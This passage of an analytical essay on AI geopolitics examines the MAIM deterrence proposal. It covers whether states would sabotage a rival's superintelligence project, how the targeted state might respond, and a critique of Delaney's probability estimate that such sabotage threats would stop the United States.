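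Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the faster race she favours, states could follow each other's progress if developers published test results and revealed roughly how much computing power they used. She does not expect them to publish everything. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so make fewer mistakes in a crisis.

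A government might fear that openness would put it at a disadvantage if its rival stayed secretive. Kreps acknowledges this and suggests that states could reveal information in small, verifiable steps. She thinks even rivals have a reason to do this, because neither wants a catastrophic misunderstanding.

Her argument depends heavily on the wait being long. Brundage predicts in the same volume that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, speeding up would remove little of the uncertainty that worries Kreps and would leave less time to set up the reporting she wants. The uncertainty might not end with AGI either, because states would still have to guess how quickly each other's systems were improving and what those systems could do in a war.

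Openness would also leave Fearon's commitment problem unsolved. Openness helps if B wrongly believes that A is about to dominate, but if B is right, it will only confirm B's fears.

There may be two dangerous periods. Before AGI, a state might attack because it misunderstands what its rival is doing. After AGI, Burdette and Demelash argue, the state that has it might attack because it knows its monopoly is about to end. A faster race would bring the second period closer.

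### How A might respond

Mueller sorts the ways to discourage a preventive attack into three strategies. He is writing about a state that has not yet been attacked, but A would have much the same choices after a first act of sabotage.

| Strategy | What A does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Hardens, hides and duplicates its facilities, or strikes B's forces first | A pays most of the cost at once, and B can look for the remaining weak points |
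| Threaten and respond | Promises to retaliate | B may doubt the threat or expect to hide its own role |
| Reassure and reward | Makes peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology | B may not trust the benefits to last |

A cannot do all of these fully. If it makes its data centres invulnerable, for example, it can no longer use their vulnerability to reassure B. Mueller favours measures that protect A without threatening B, such as spreading AI work over more sites. Frelinger and Mueller build their Rideout strategy around this resilience. But private companies own most of the American facilities, and Mueller expects them to resist paying for protection if they don't see the need.

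Better defences might let A continue. Delaney considers the possibility that American developers would move their work into hardened underground data centres or spread it across many sites, though China might catch up while they did so. Hardening could therefore satisfy B if it was mainly worried about A's lead, but not if it wanted to keep superintelligence from being built at all.

A might threaten to damage B's AI if B damages A's, but this might not deter B if B is losing the AI race. Mueller, citing his commentary with Rehman and Mazarr, notes that a state in that position might gladly trade its "rook for an opponent's queen". A would have to threaten something B valued more, such as its armed forces or its economy. B might then doubt that A would carry out the threat, because doing so could start a much larger war.

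The credibility of these threats depends on how severe B's attack is. Mueller thinks that a large missile attack would be easy to trace and that American nuclear and conventional forces probably do much to discourage one. B might get away with a small act of sabotage, especially if it could hide its involvement, but that might do too little damage to change A's plans. An attack that stopped A's work for months would risk heavy retaliation. Cyberattacks may be B's best way to avoid this problem, if they can do lasting damage without making A's government feel it has to respond with force.

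### Would A give way?

Rehman and colleagues object that A may lose as much by stopping as by being attacked. This objection is strongest when A would keep nothing by complying. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do enough harm to deter a determined rival.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a more extreme case. Leaders will keep racing despite the risk if they think that losing the race would mean losing their country's sovereignty, and consider this worse than nuclear war. This would apply to A if it expected B to overtake it as soon as A slowed down. A would find giving way much less frightening if B slowed down too.

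Delaney is more optimistic. He thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, and that an agreement letting both countries survive as important powers would meet most American goals. The US government could also give way without admitting it, for instance by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. He accepts that officials who favoured confrontation might prevail, particularly if they could portray an agreement as submission.

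A government is more likely to accept such an agreement before an attack than after one that has killed its citizens. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Japan hoped that the United States would eventually accept a settlement, but the attack on Pearl Harbor made Americans determined to fight. Sabotage without casualties might cause less anger, but Iraq became more determined to get a nuclear weapon after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor.

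### Delaney's estimate

Delaney combines these questions in an estimate of whether MAIM would stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He gives three premises, each with a probability:

1. China will expect a superintelligence held only by the United States to disempower it almost completely, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power (70 per cent).
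2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. The probability of each other outcome follows from the same figures.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
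| China expects it but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes such a delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes such a delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. But his second premise already requires a delay of that length, so by his figures the chance of such a delay is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is better understood as the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives up developing superintelligence alone. By the same figures, there is a 17 per cent chance that the delay happens and the United States refuses, which could lead to a much larger war.

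Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", but he can multiply their probabilities without assuming this if each is conditional on the earlier premises, as his wording implies. The final 60 per cent would then already assume that China had attacked. Independence matters if he instead estimated how willing the United States would be to back down in general, and used that figure for the cases in which China attacks. Delaney says China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the two premises may not be independent.

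Suppose that China expects to be disempowered and that the United States has a 60 per cent chance of backing down if attacked. In every row of the next table, China's overall probability of attacking is also 60 per cent, but the rows differ in how its decision depends on the likely American response. The last column includes the 70 per cent chance that the first premise is true.

| How China decides | Attacks if the US would back down | Attacks if it would not | Chance that China attacks and the US backs down |
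|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot predict the response | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| It can partly predict the response | 80% | 30% | 34% |
| It can predict the response perfectly and attacks only if it will win | 100% | 0% | 42% |
| It attacks more often when both sides are ready to fight | 50% | 75% | 21% |

The last row could apply during a war over Taiwan, when China would be more willing to attack and the United States less willing to give way.

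The estimate also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM's supporters, in which the United States expects China to attack, does not want to fight, and so never begins an open race. China would then have no reason to attack, so Delaney's second premise would be false even though the threat had worked. If this happened in a quarter of the cases in which China expected to be disempowered, and his other figures applied to the rest, the chance that MAIM stopped the United States would rise to about 36 per cent. About half of that would come from cases without an attack.

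The result is also sensitive to small changes in Delaney's judgements. If each of his figures were ten percentage points higher, the chance of success would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent. Changing only the third figure from 60 to 40 per cent would swap the probabilities of the last two outcomes in the first of these two tables, making the United States more likely to refuse to back down after an attack (25 per cent) than to give way (17 per cent).
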